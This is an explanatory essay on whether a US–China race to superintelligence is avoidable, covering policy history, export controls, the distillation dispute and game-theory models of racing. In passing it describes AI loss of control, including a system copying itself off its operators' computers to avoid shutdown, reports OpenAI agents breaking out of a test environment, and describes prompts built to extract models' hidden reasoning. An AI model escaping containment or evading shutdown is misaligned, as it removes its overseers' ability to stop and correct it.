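# Is an AI race between nations avoidable, and should the leading country aim to win it?

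## What is meant by a race between nations to build advanced AI?

An AI race between nations is a contest in which countries speed up AI development because each wants to reach some capability before the others. The phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, dates American worry about such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

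Whether countries are racing depends partly on their motives. Two countries can both build AI quickly, for profit or to improve hospitals, without racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count a country as racing only if its AI policy is driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before everyone else. Such a country avoids any rule that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. Believing there is a race is different from being in one. As early as 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race in *An AI race for strategic advantage*.

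### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. The same system could draft a contract and plan a chemistry experiment, each about as well as a professional. Definitions differ in how capable AGI must be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require it to match the most competent humans in every field, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) requires only that it can automate most human tasks. This difference helps explain why a few researchers think AGI is already here.

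Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. It might design a weapon that no human engineer would have thought of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Researchers still use the word in this sense, but in September 2026 President Trump ordered all federal departments and agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. So an American official who says "superintelligence" may mean any AI, including the tools used in a children's competition.

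Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run AI, and it comes from specialised chips. American firms and their allies have far more of it than Chinese firms. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad, are meant to preserve that gap. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on China in October 2022. The Trump administration has since loosened some of them, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip there under certain conditions.

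A country's lead is the time the second country would need to match what the first can do now. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more. It argued that the United States could extend this to 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones.

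A country's lead in AI matters more if AI takes over AI research. AI agents already do a modest part of this work by writing much of the code that AI engineering depends on. If such systems came to do nearly all the research, each generation could build the next one faster, a runaway process that many authors call an intelligence explosion. Amadori and colleagues explain that the first country to reach that point might never lose its lead, because its progress would no longer depend on how many human experts it had, only on how good its AI was, and its AI would already be the best.

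Loss of control means that an AI acts against its makers' intentions in ways they can no longer stop. For example, a system might copy itself onto outside computers before its operators can shut it down.

### Three contests with one name

People use "AI race" for at least three contests, and a country could win one of them while losing another.

One kind of race is commercial. Companies compete for customers, staff and money, both within countries and between them. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one among around five companies, perhaps just two. A country wins the commercial race when its products spread. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, defined victory as the outcome in which "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. No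 win is permanent, because customers can always switch.

Another kind of race is over military adoption, or how fast armed forces put AI into drones, targeting, intelligence and cyber operations. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the winner would be the country that could "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting". Having the best model matters less here than getting a good one into use. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The winner of this kind of race would have a stronger military for some years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent advocate of racing, grants that a country can fall behind on one or two ordinary military technologies and make up the difference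 elsewhere. He makes an exception for superintelligence in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

That exception is the contest to reach superintelligence first. Winning it would mean gaining an advantage so great that the loser could not recover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think only this contest should be called a race, because a race needs a finish. They point out that countries also compete over economic growth but are not in a GDP race.

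Many people doubt that AI development has a finish line. Anthropic, which strongly wants America to be ahead, warns that the word "race" can give the false impression that there is a point after which one side has conclusively won. Sam Roggeveen discusses the same doubt in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* by comparing AI with the atomic bomb. Being first mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the United States. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War.

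Both sides of the dispute over selling American chips to China say they want America to win the AI race, but they disagree about what the government should do because they have different races in mind. Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Both positions make sense if the race is for market share. To people who fear a race to superintelligence, selling those chips gives China what it most lacks.

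### Decisive strategic advantage and the security dilemma

The finish line in such a race is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines it as superiority great enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term but mean much the same when they write of "robust military superiority" or a "decisive economic and military advantage".

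Amadori and colleagues reconstruct how a country is supposed to come to dominate others through AI. A country with a slight lead automates AI research, which widens the gap. It then uses its AI to develop weapons, missile defence and cyberattacks. Eventually it can disable a rival's forces cheaply and with little risk, and can forbid anyone else to run an AI programme. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds two conditions. The leap in military power must be very fast, because rivals could match a gradual one or attack the project before it succeeded. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities can refuse orders.

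To illustrate how much superiority would be enough, Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce the same mismatch, because AI would compress decades of military research into that time. Mateusz also cites Iraq, but as a failure, because there, as in Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States was by every measure the stronger party and still could not install the political order it wanted. Bostrom's definition seems to require both defeating an army and governing afterwards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists further questions that a country with this strategy would have to answer, such as how intelligent the AI must be and whether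 mass persuasion could replace force.

The mere possibility of such an advantage could set off a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose the United States builds AI that can track submarines and intercept missiles, purely to protect itself. China's safety depends on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and the new system threatens that ability. China speeds up its AI programme or makes plans to strike American data centres, and the United States takes this as proof that it was right to hurry. This spiral can start even if neither government wants conquest. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to guess at the other's strength.

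### The argument for racing

The case that the leading country should try to win has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The rival will race whatever we do.
2. Whoever arrives first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. The leader can stay ahead and keep its AI under control.
4. No agreement to hold back could be reached or checked.

Therefore the leading country should aim to win.

Aschenbrenner defends something close to all of this in Situational Awareness. He expects China to make an all-out effort once it grasps what AGI would mean for its power. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because either party could abandon the deal and sprint for superintelligence. His support for the claims about staying ahead and in control is conditional. He thinks American labs guard their secrets so badly that China could steal the lead. He also thinks control depends on the size of the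 lead. A country two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, while a lead of two months would leave no margin.

The list leaves two assumptions unstated. One is that AI this powerful is feasible soon; if it were fifty years off, there would be little reason to hurry. The other is that it matters who wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate a self-interested argument for this from a moral one. The self-interested argument, which applies equally to China, is that any country should fear a rival with a decisive advantage. The moral argument is that a liberal democracy would be less likely to abuse that advantage.

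Opponents dispute different parts of this argument. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, denies that China is racing in his article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Rendall and colleagues also see no clear sign that China is bent on reaching superintelligence first, but they think it might feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting on a race. Their main objection is therefore to the words "whatever we do".

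Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by Roggeveen, denies that the leading country would gain a lasting advantage. He thinks Chinese labs are close enough behind American ones that they would probably reach superintelligence soon after them, much as the Soviet Union followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share this doubt, arguing that even if AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, it would not necessarily dominate one at level 29. Amadori and colleagues describe a broad family of views, which they call the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much of human work without letting any one country overpower the rest.

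Katzke and Futerman accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, but they deny that the winner would be safe. They argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its maker's survival if it slipped out of control. They also reject the premise about agreements, arguing that a superintelligence project would look so different from civilian AI that inspectors could tell the two apart.

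### Predicting a race and wanting to win it

The case for racing combines a prediction that the race is unavoidable with advice that the leading country should aim to win it. The premises about the rival and about agreements support only the prediction, and even if both are true, the leading country could choose not to race. The advice follows only if the prize is also real and the winner could keep it.

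A person can therefore accept the prediction that countries will race but reject the advice to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a detailed scenario in which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues predict a race between the United States and China without endorsing one. Someone who expects both countries to race, and expects the winner to lose control of its AI, has no reason to want her own country to lead. She might put her hopes in safety research, or in threats to sabotage any project that gets too close to winning.

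Someone could also consistently believe that there would be no race if America held back, and still favour starting one. This position is compatible with Mateusz's formulation of the case for racing, which is that an American project is the country's best option even if it provokes a Chinese one.

The main positions in the debate are these:

- Some want the United States to win outright, and a congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 that it set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. Aschenbrenner belongs here, although he would offer China a deal once it was clear that America was going to win.
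- Anthropic wants to lead first and then negotiate, using export controls to secure the lead. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety and expects them to go best while America has a large advantage.
- Katzke and Futerman want governments to agree limits before anyone builds superintelligence. Each side would hold back because it could check that the other was doing the same.
- Others would have nations build the most advanced AI jointly, in a single project that several states own and govern. Rendall and colleagues compare the idea with the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, American proposals of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.
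- A last group denies that there is a race, or at least that governments are running the one people fear. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, wanted American leadership in AI but thought it far from clear what "winning" would consist of.

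## Are the United States and China racing toward the same thing?

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI, though they accepted that the rhetoric had moved that way and that some people believed a race had begun. They define a race by the competitors' motives, so whether their claim still holds depends on what governments and companies on each side say they want, and on whether they spend and trade accordingly.

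### How race language entered American policy

One of the aims of China's 2017 AI plan was to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, which gave Americans some grounds for worry. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 slide deck *AGI* put that phrase beside Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

American companies soon found the idea useful. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

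Official policy followed. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls the next year. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that policymakers at first worried about anyone who might misuse advanced AI, then only about China. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the idea spread through Washington that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever had it first dominate for good.

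The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but became less sure of the goal, and its own officials disagreed about what it was. Its July 2025 action plan begins by saying the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and victor. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

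### What China's government says it wants

The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its goal is to get AI used across industry to raise growth and cope with the country's demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but only to promise that the country will "explore development paths" toward it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that many countries can profit from at once.

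In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers thought current methods were a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state investment in a project like the Manhattan Project. In their account, the government mainly wants AI to help China move away from an economy built on low-cost exports.

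China's government also wants to help write the rules for AI. In February 2025 leading Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. That summer Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries formed a World Artificial Intelligence Co-operation Organisation, based in Shanghai, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), a reprint from The Economist.

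Statements for foreign readers are weak evidence of a government's intentions, because a government that was secretly racing could publish the same statements. For example, *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), published in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, urged both countries to move past zero-sum thinking but accepted that "healthy competition" was inevitable.

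Chips and money are better evidence of China's aims. Transformer points out that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which any serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. By contrast, Amadori and colleagues cite an announced investment of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, in AI and robotics. They also cite reports that Chinese AI leaders were warned against travelling to the United States because they might be detained or pressed to reveal secrets. The warnings suggest that officials regard these people as strategic assets. But the investment in AI and robotics fits a plan to modernise factories at least as well as a race to superintelligence.

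### What Chinese companies say they want

China's AI companies have more ambitious goals than those in the government's plans. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. In September 2026, ChinaTechNews stated that Chinese labs were as focused on creating superintelligence as their American rivals.

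Chinese AI companies have had much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer treats this difference as a reason to doubt that the Chinese companies are really racing, but it is a weak reason, because a company can badly want something it can't afford. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gives a better reason. He says Chinese developers are racing in other ways, toward efficiency, wide adoption and AI in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants these things.

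Chinese researchers also disagree with Silicon Valley, and with one another, about how to reach AGI. The dominant American view is that developers can get there by training language models with more and more compute. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. A government that took their advice would invest more in robots and less in enormous data centres. It would still be pursuing AGI, but Americans looking for signs of a race might not recognise that.

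### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* makes the fullest case against the existence of a race. He argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, and he finds that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. He thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country hold and extend its advantage indefinitely, but he argues that China has not been competing for that.

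He also argues that the story serves the companies that tell it. Transformer gives examples. When California considered a law in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its recommendations for the action plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. The claim could still be true, and Transformer grants that some of the people making it are sincere. The Transformer article is not an independent check on Ó hÉigeartaigh, because it draws on a paper he wrote with the article's author.

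The argument's most important point is that the story could become true because people believe it. Werner (2024) had already described this process in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. American labs tell Washington that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subject to whoever leads. If Chinese leaders, who are also listening, come to believe this, they could pour resources into catching up or try to stop the leader, for example by disrupting the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. Americans would then take either response as proof that they had been right to race.

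Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that confusion about the stakes is dangerous in itself. Some people will push their country toward superintelligence, while others will consider superintelligence a fantasy but support many of the same policies to stay ahead in what they see as an ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held very different ideas of what the weapons could destroy.

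There is little direct evidence that American talk has changed Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its action plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh predicts, but it is only one person's account.

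His claim that Chinese officials regard very powerful AI as remote is harder to defend after events in 2026. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. Such a rule is needed only if self-improving models are a real prospect. In September, when OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control".

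Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a similar change in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments from May 2026. When Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Then they began to worry that American companies could develop such tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee expects Beijing to write stricter rules for AI agents while deploying the agents faster, because it also sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

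Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, published an essay on 13 September that shows the same fear of American capabilities. He warned that "certain countries" could mass-produce cyber weapons with American models. He proposed defensive remedies, such as better tools for assessing risks and dealing with vulnerabilities. A security dilemma might begin this way even if no one in Beijing wants superintelligence.

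### How far behind is China?

Analysts usually estimate the gap in model ability in months, by counting how long a Chinese model took to match an American model's score on some test. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of test. Werner, using public benchmarks, put China about a year behind in August 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke judged that two Chinese models from the same year, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, matched the best in the West.

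Anthropic's estimate of several months or more, from May 2026, falls between the two. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since it competes with Chinese companies and campaigns for tighter export controls. Comparisons of publicly available models can understate the American lead, because they leave out systems that companies keep private or, like Mythos, share with only a few users. The gap may have narrowed since the spring. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese labs have released many impressive models since April, and that a government adviser thinks Beijing may no longer need to make chip supplies a condition of talks about AI.

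The gap in compute is much larger. ChinaTechNews reports a September 2026 estimate that China has access to about one-seventh as much computing power as America. The article gives no method, but the figure seems to cover all the computing power China can use, including imported chips. It is therefore compatible with the much lower estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The Huawei figure compares one year's output from two companies and excludes Nvidia chips already running in Chinese data centres.

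China is less far behind than one might expect with a seventh of the compute. This is partly because its developers have adapted to American controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how they have responded with more efficient models, better software and chips that comply with the export rules. AI knowledge also spreads easily. Werner noted in 2024 that Meta was giving away models close to the best available, which anyone in China could build on. A third explanation, distillation, is the most disputed.

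### The dispute over distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a rival's expensive research without paying to repeat it. Records of the stronger model's reasoning are especially valuable, so American companies try to hide them.

American complaints go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic made wider accusations early in 2026, and the White House followed with a memo in April. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu).

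The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' allegation that DeepSeek has run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. They say Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and Z.AI took billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly used fake accounts and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to disguise where requests came from. The models' real reasoning is hidden, so some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

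In a passage CyberScoop quotes, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also disputed the well-known claim that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for $5.6 million, saying the figure left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had taken.

They were more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". That wording matters to the question of a national race because directing the campaigns would show that catching up was government policy. If the government merely knew about them, it may be tolerating companies that have found a cheap way to compete.

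China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies.

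The ministry has a point about distillation. Developers everywhere distil models, often their own, and doing so is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. But a general defence of the technique does not rebut the allegations about fake accounts and disguised traffic. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry protested again in October, when Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

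Nobody knows how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but they cannot show how much worse Chinese models would be without it. Reuters also says the practice could weaken American chip controls, because Chinese developers can draw on the abilities of American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has called distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

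In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argues that the distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. If the companies block it and Chinese models still keep pace, distillation cannot have been the main reason they kept up.

A lab that relies on distillation needs someone else to build the stronger model first, so distillation is poor evidence that the lab expects to reach superintelligence before everyone else. Distillation also makes racing less rewarding for the leader. Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare that AI knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up a country's competitors.

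### The H200 chips

American chip policy does not look like that of a government racing to superintelligence. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It later approved sales of the more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. A president who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the rest would be very unlikely to sell his main rival the chips it most needed to build it.

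China's response was just as odd for a country supposedly in the same race. Lee reports that Beijing delayed purchases of the H200 while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. China's leading AI companies wanted the chips, especially for work that Chinese chips could not yet do. The government was still holding up the deal at the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, but a few weeks later People's Daily complained about American restrictions on chips.

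If Chinese leaders expected someone to reach superintelligence within a year or two, they would have had good reason to take every chip on offer. Their hesitation makes more sense if they expect AI to matter for decades and want a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. This is limited evidence, however. Lee describes a dispute between security hawks and people who prioritize development, and either camp could prevail. The United States still withholds its most advanced chips and the machines for making them.

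### Which race is real?

There is strong evidence of a commercial race, in which each country is trying to win users from the other with its government's help. The Trump administration wants the world to run on American technology, and China has backed open models that anyone can download and adapt. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke credit DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot with setting the global standard for such models, and say their success had already changed the plans of American companies, including OpenAI.

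The two countries are also competing to put AI to military use. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). Papers and patents show what researchers are working on, but China's military may never field most of that work.

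Triolo argued in 2025 that China's leading AI companies had little or no connection to its military, and that no government would let military-linked firms send sensitive data to foreign cloud services. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that people in China's armed forces and defence companies had typed weapons plans and surveillance data into Claude. If Anthropic is right, Triolo was too confident about what Chinese institutions would allow. The activity on both sides shows that both militaries want the technology, but not who is ahead.

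The evidence for a race to superintelligence is much stronger for companies than for governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that American companies were running this race among themselves and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. Leading Chinese labs now state the same goal, so the contest between companies has become international. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", but he has also let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. China has shown no public sign of a national project to build superintelligence first.

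China could have a secret project. Rendall and colleagues observe only that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are not yet visible, and a government that hid its work well would leave few traces. Beijing could also change course quickly by gathering the country's chips into one programme. But the case for racing starts from the premise that China will race whatever America does, and for now that is a forecast with little support from what Beijing has done so far.

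## Does competition force both countries to race?

A government can join a race even if it would rather not have one. China's leaders may have no plan today to build superintelligence first, but they could still decide that they can't let the United States be the only country that has it. American leaders could reason the same way about China. Whether that reasoning is sound depends mostly on how dangerous each government thinks racing would be and whether it expects the other to hold back.

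Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. People who call the AI race unavoidable usually mean this game. In a stag hunt, each country's best choice is to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone.

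### How one game turns into the other

This example uses invented numbers. Two countries each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. Each values winning safely at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Losing safely, meaning the rival wins and keeps its AI under control, is worth 0.2. An agreement that both sides keep is worth 0.8 to each, because each gives up winning but avoids living under the other.

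If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, and hurrying creates a 40% chance of catastrophe. Each country's expected value is therefore 0.6 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.36. If only one country races, it wins unless its AI causes a catastrophe, which has probability q. Its expected value is then 1 − q, and the other country's is 0.2 × (1 − q).

| What a country does | Its expected value if racing alone is 10% dangerous | Its expected value if racing alone is 30% dangerous |
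|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does the rival | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Races while the rival holds back | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Holds back while the rival races | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Races, and so does the rival | 0.36 | 0.36 |

At 10%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country gets 0.9 by racing and only 0.8 by keeping to the agreement. If its rival races, it gets 0.36 by racing too and only 0.18 by staying out. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.36 each, when they could have had 0.8 each under the agreement.

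When q = 0.3, the game is a stag hunt. Racing against a restrained rival brings 0.7, less than the 0.8 from the agreement, so a country that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. The game becomes a stag hunt once q rises above 0.2, the point where the lone racer's payoff of 1 − q equals the payoff from the agreement.

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium in the stag hunt, meaning a set of choices that no player would change alone, because a country whose rival is racing gets 0.36 by joining in and 0.14 by staying out. The outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. If the danger of racing alone is 30%, a country that holds back gains 0.1 if its rival also holds back and loses 0.22 if its rival races, so it should hold back only if it is at least 69% sure that the rival will too. If the danger were 40%, it would need to be only 55% sure.

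The value of losing doesn't affect where the switch comes, because a country deciding whether to break an agreement compares keeping it with winning. It does affect how much the country needs to trust its rival. If the danger were 30%, a country would have to be 75% sure that its rival would keep the agreement if losing were as bad as a catastrophe, but only 50% sure if losing were worth 0.5. So in this game, the prospect of a terrible Chinese victory is a good reason for America to demand strong assurances from China, but it doesn't show that America must race.

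### How much danger is enough?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses nearly the same game and gives a general rule for when it becomes a stag hunt. The level of danger required depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is, both measured from the situation in which nobody builds superintelligence. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the danger must reach 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the danger must reach 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. In the example above, catastrophe is 0.8 worse for a country than nobody building superintelligence and winning is 0.2 better, a ratio of four, so the game becomes a stag hunt at 20%.

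Most people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as a geopolitical victory is good. One reader of the essay replied that leaders might not. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see it as a chance to live more or less forever, and could accept a large risk to get it quickly.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also considered how much racing improves a country's chances. In their model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance, but any acceleration imposes a shared cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the extra chance of being first, multiplied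 by the difference in value between coming first and second, is greater than that cost.

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. The expected gain from accelerating is a quarter of the 80-point difference, or 20. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost is below 20, but mutual restraint is also stable if the cost is above 20. If accelerating raised the chance only to 55%, a shared cost above 4 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

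The value of losing matters in RAND's game because someone always builds AGI in it. Even if both countries show restraint, they are still competing, only more carefully, and one will come second. The LessWrong essay, by contrast, assumes that restraint means nobody builds superintelligence. A government that thinks AGI is coming regardless of any agreement should therefore worry more about coming second than one that thinks an agreement could stop it.

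Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes much more bleakly that no catastrophe is bad enough to deter a race. Tan compares the country that deploys AGI first with the country that follows. If the leader's AI goes wrong, both suffer equally, so the possible disaster cancels out and the choice between leading and following depends only on the prize. In a nuclear standoff, a country can keep the peace by not striking first, but in Tan's race waiting gives no protection because the rival deploys instead.

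The mathematics is fine, but the result depends on taking the rival's deployment as given. In the earlier example, this means Tan's countries can only race or lose, and the agreement worth 0.8 is not an option. Tan accepts that this is how his model differs from RAND's game, which describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. His model therefore fits the companies already competing to build superintelligence better than it fits the two governments, which show few signs of having started.

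Tan also explains how fear of catastrophe can speed up a race. Suppose a country values winning at 1 and catastrophe at −10, and thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. It expects that winning would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth an additional 1, as much as winning itself. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples, since each has justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

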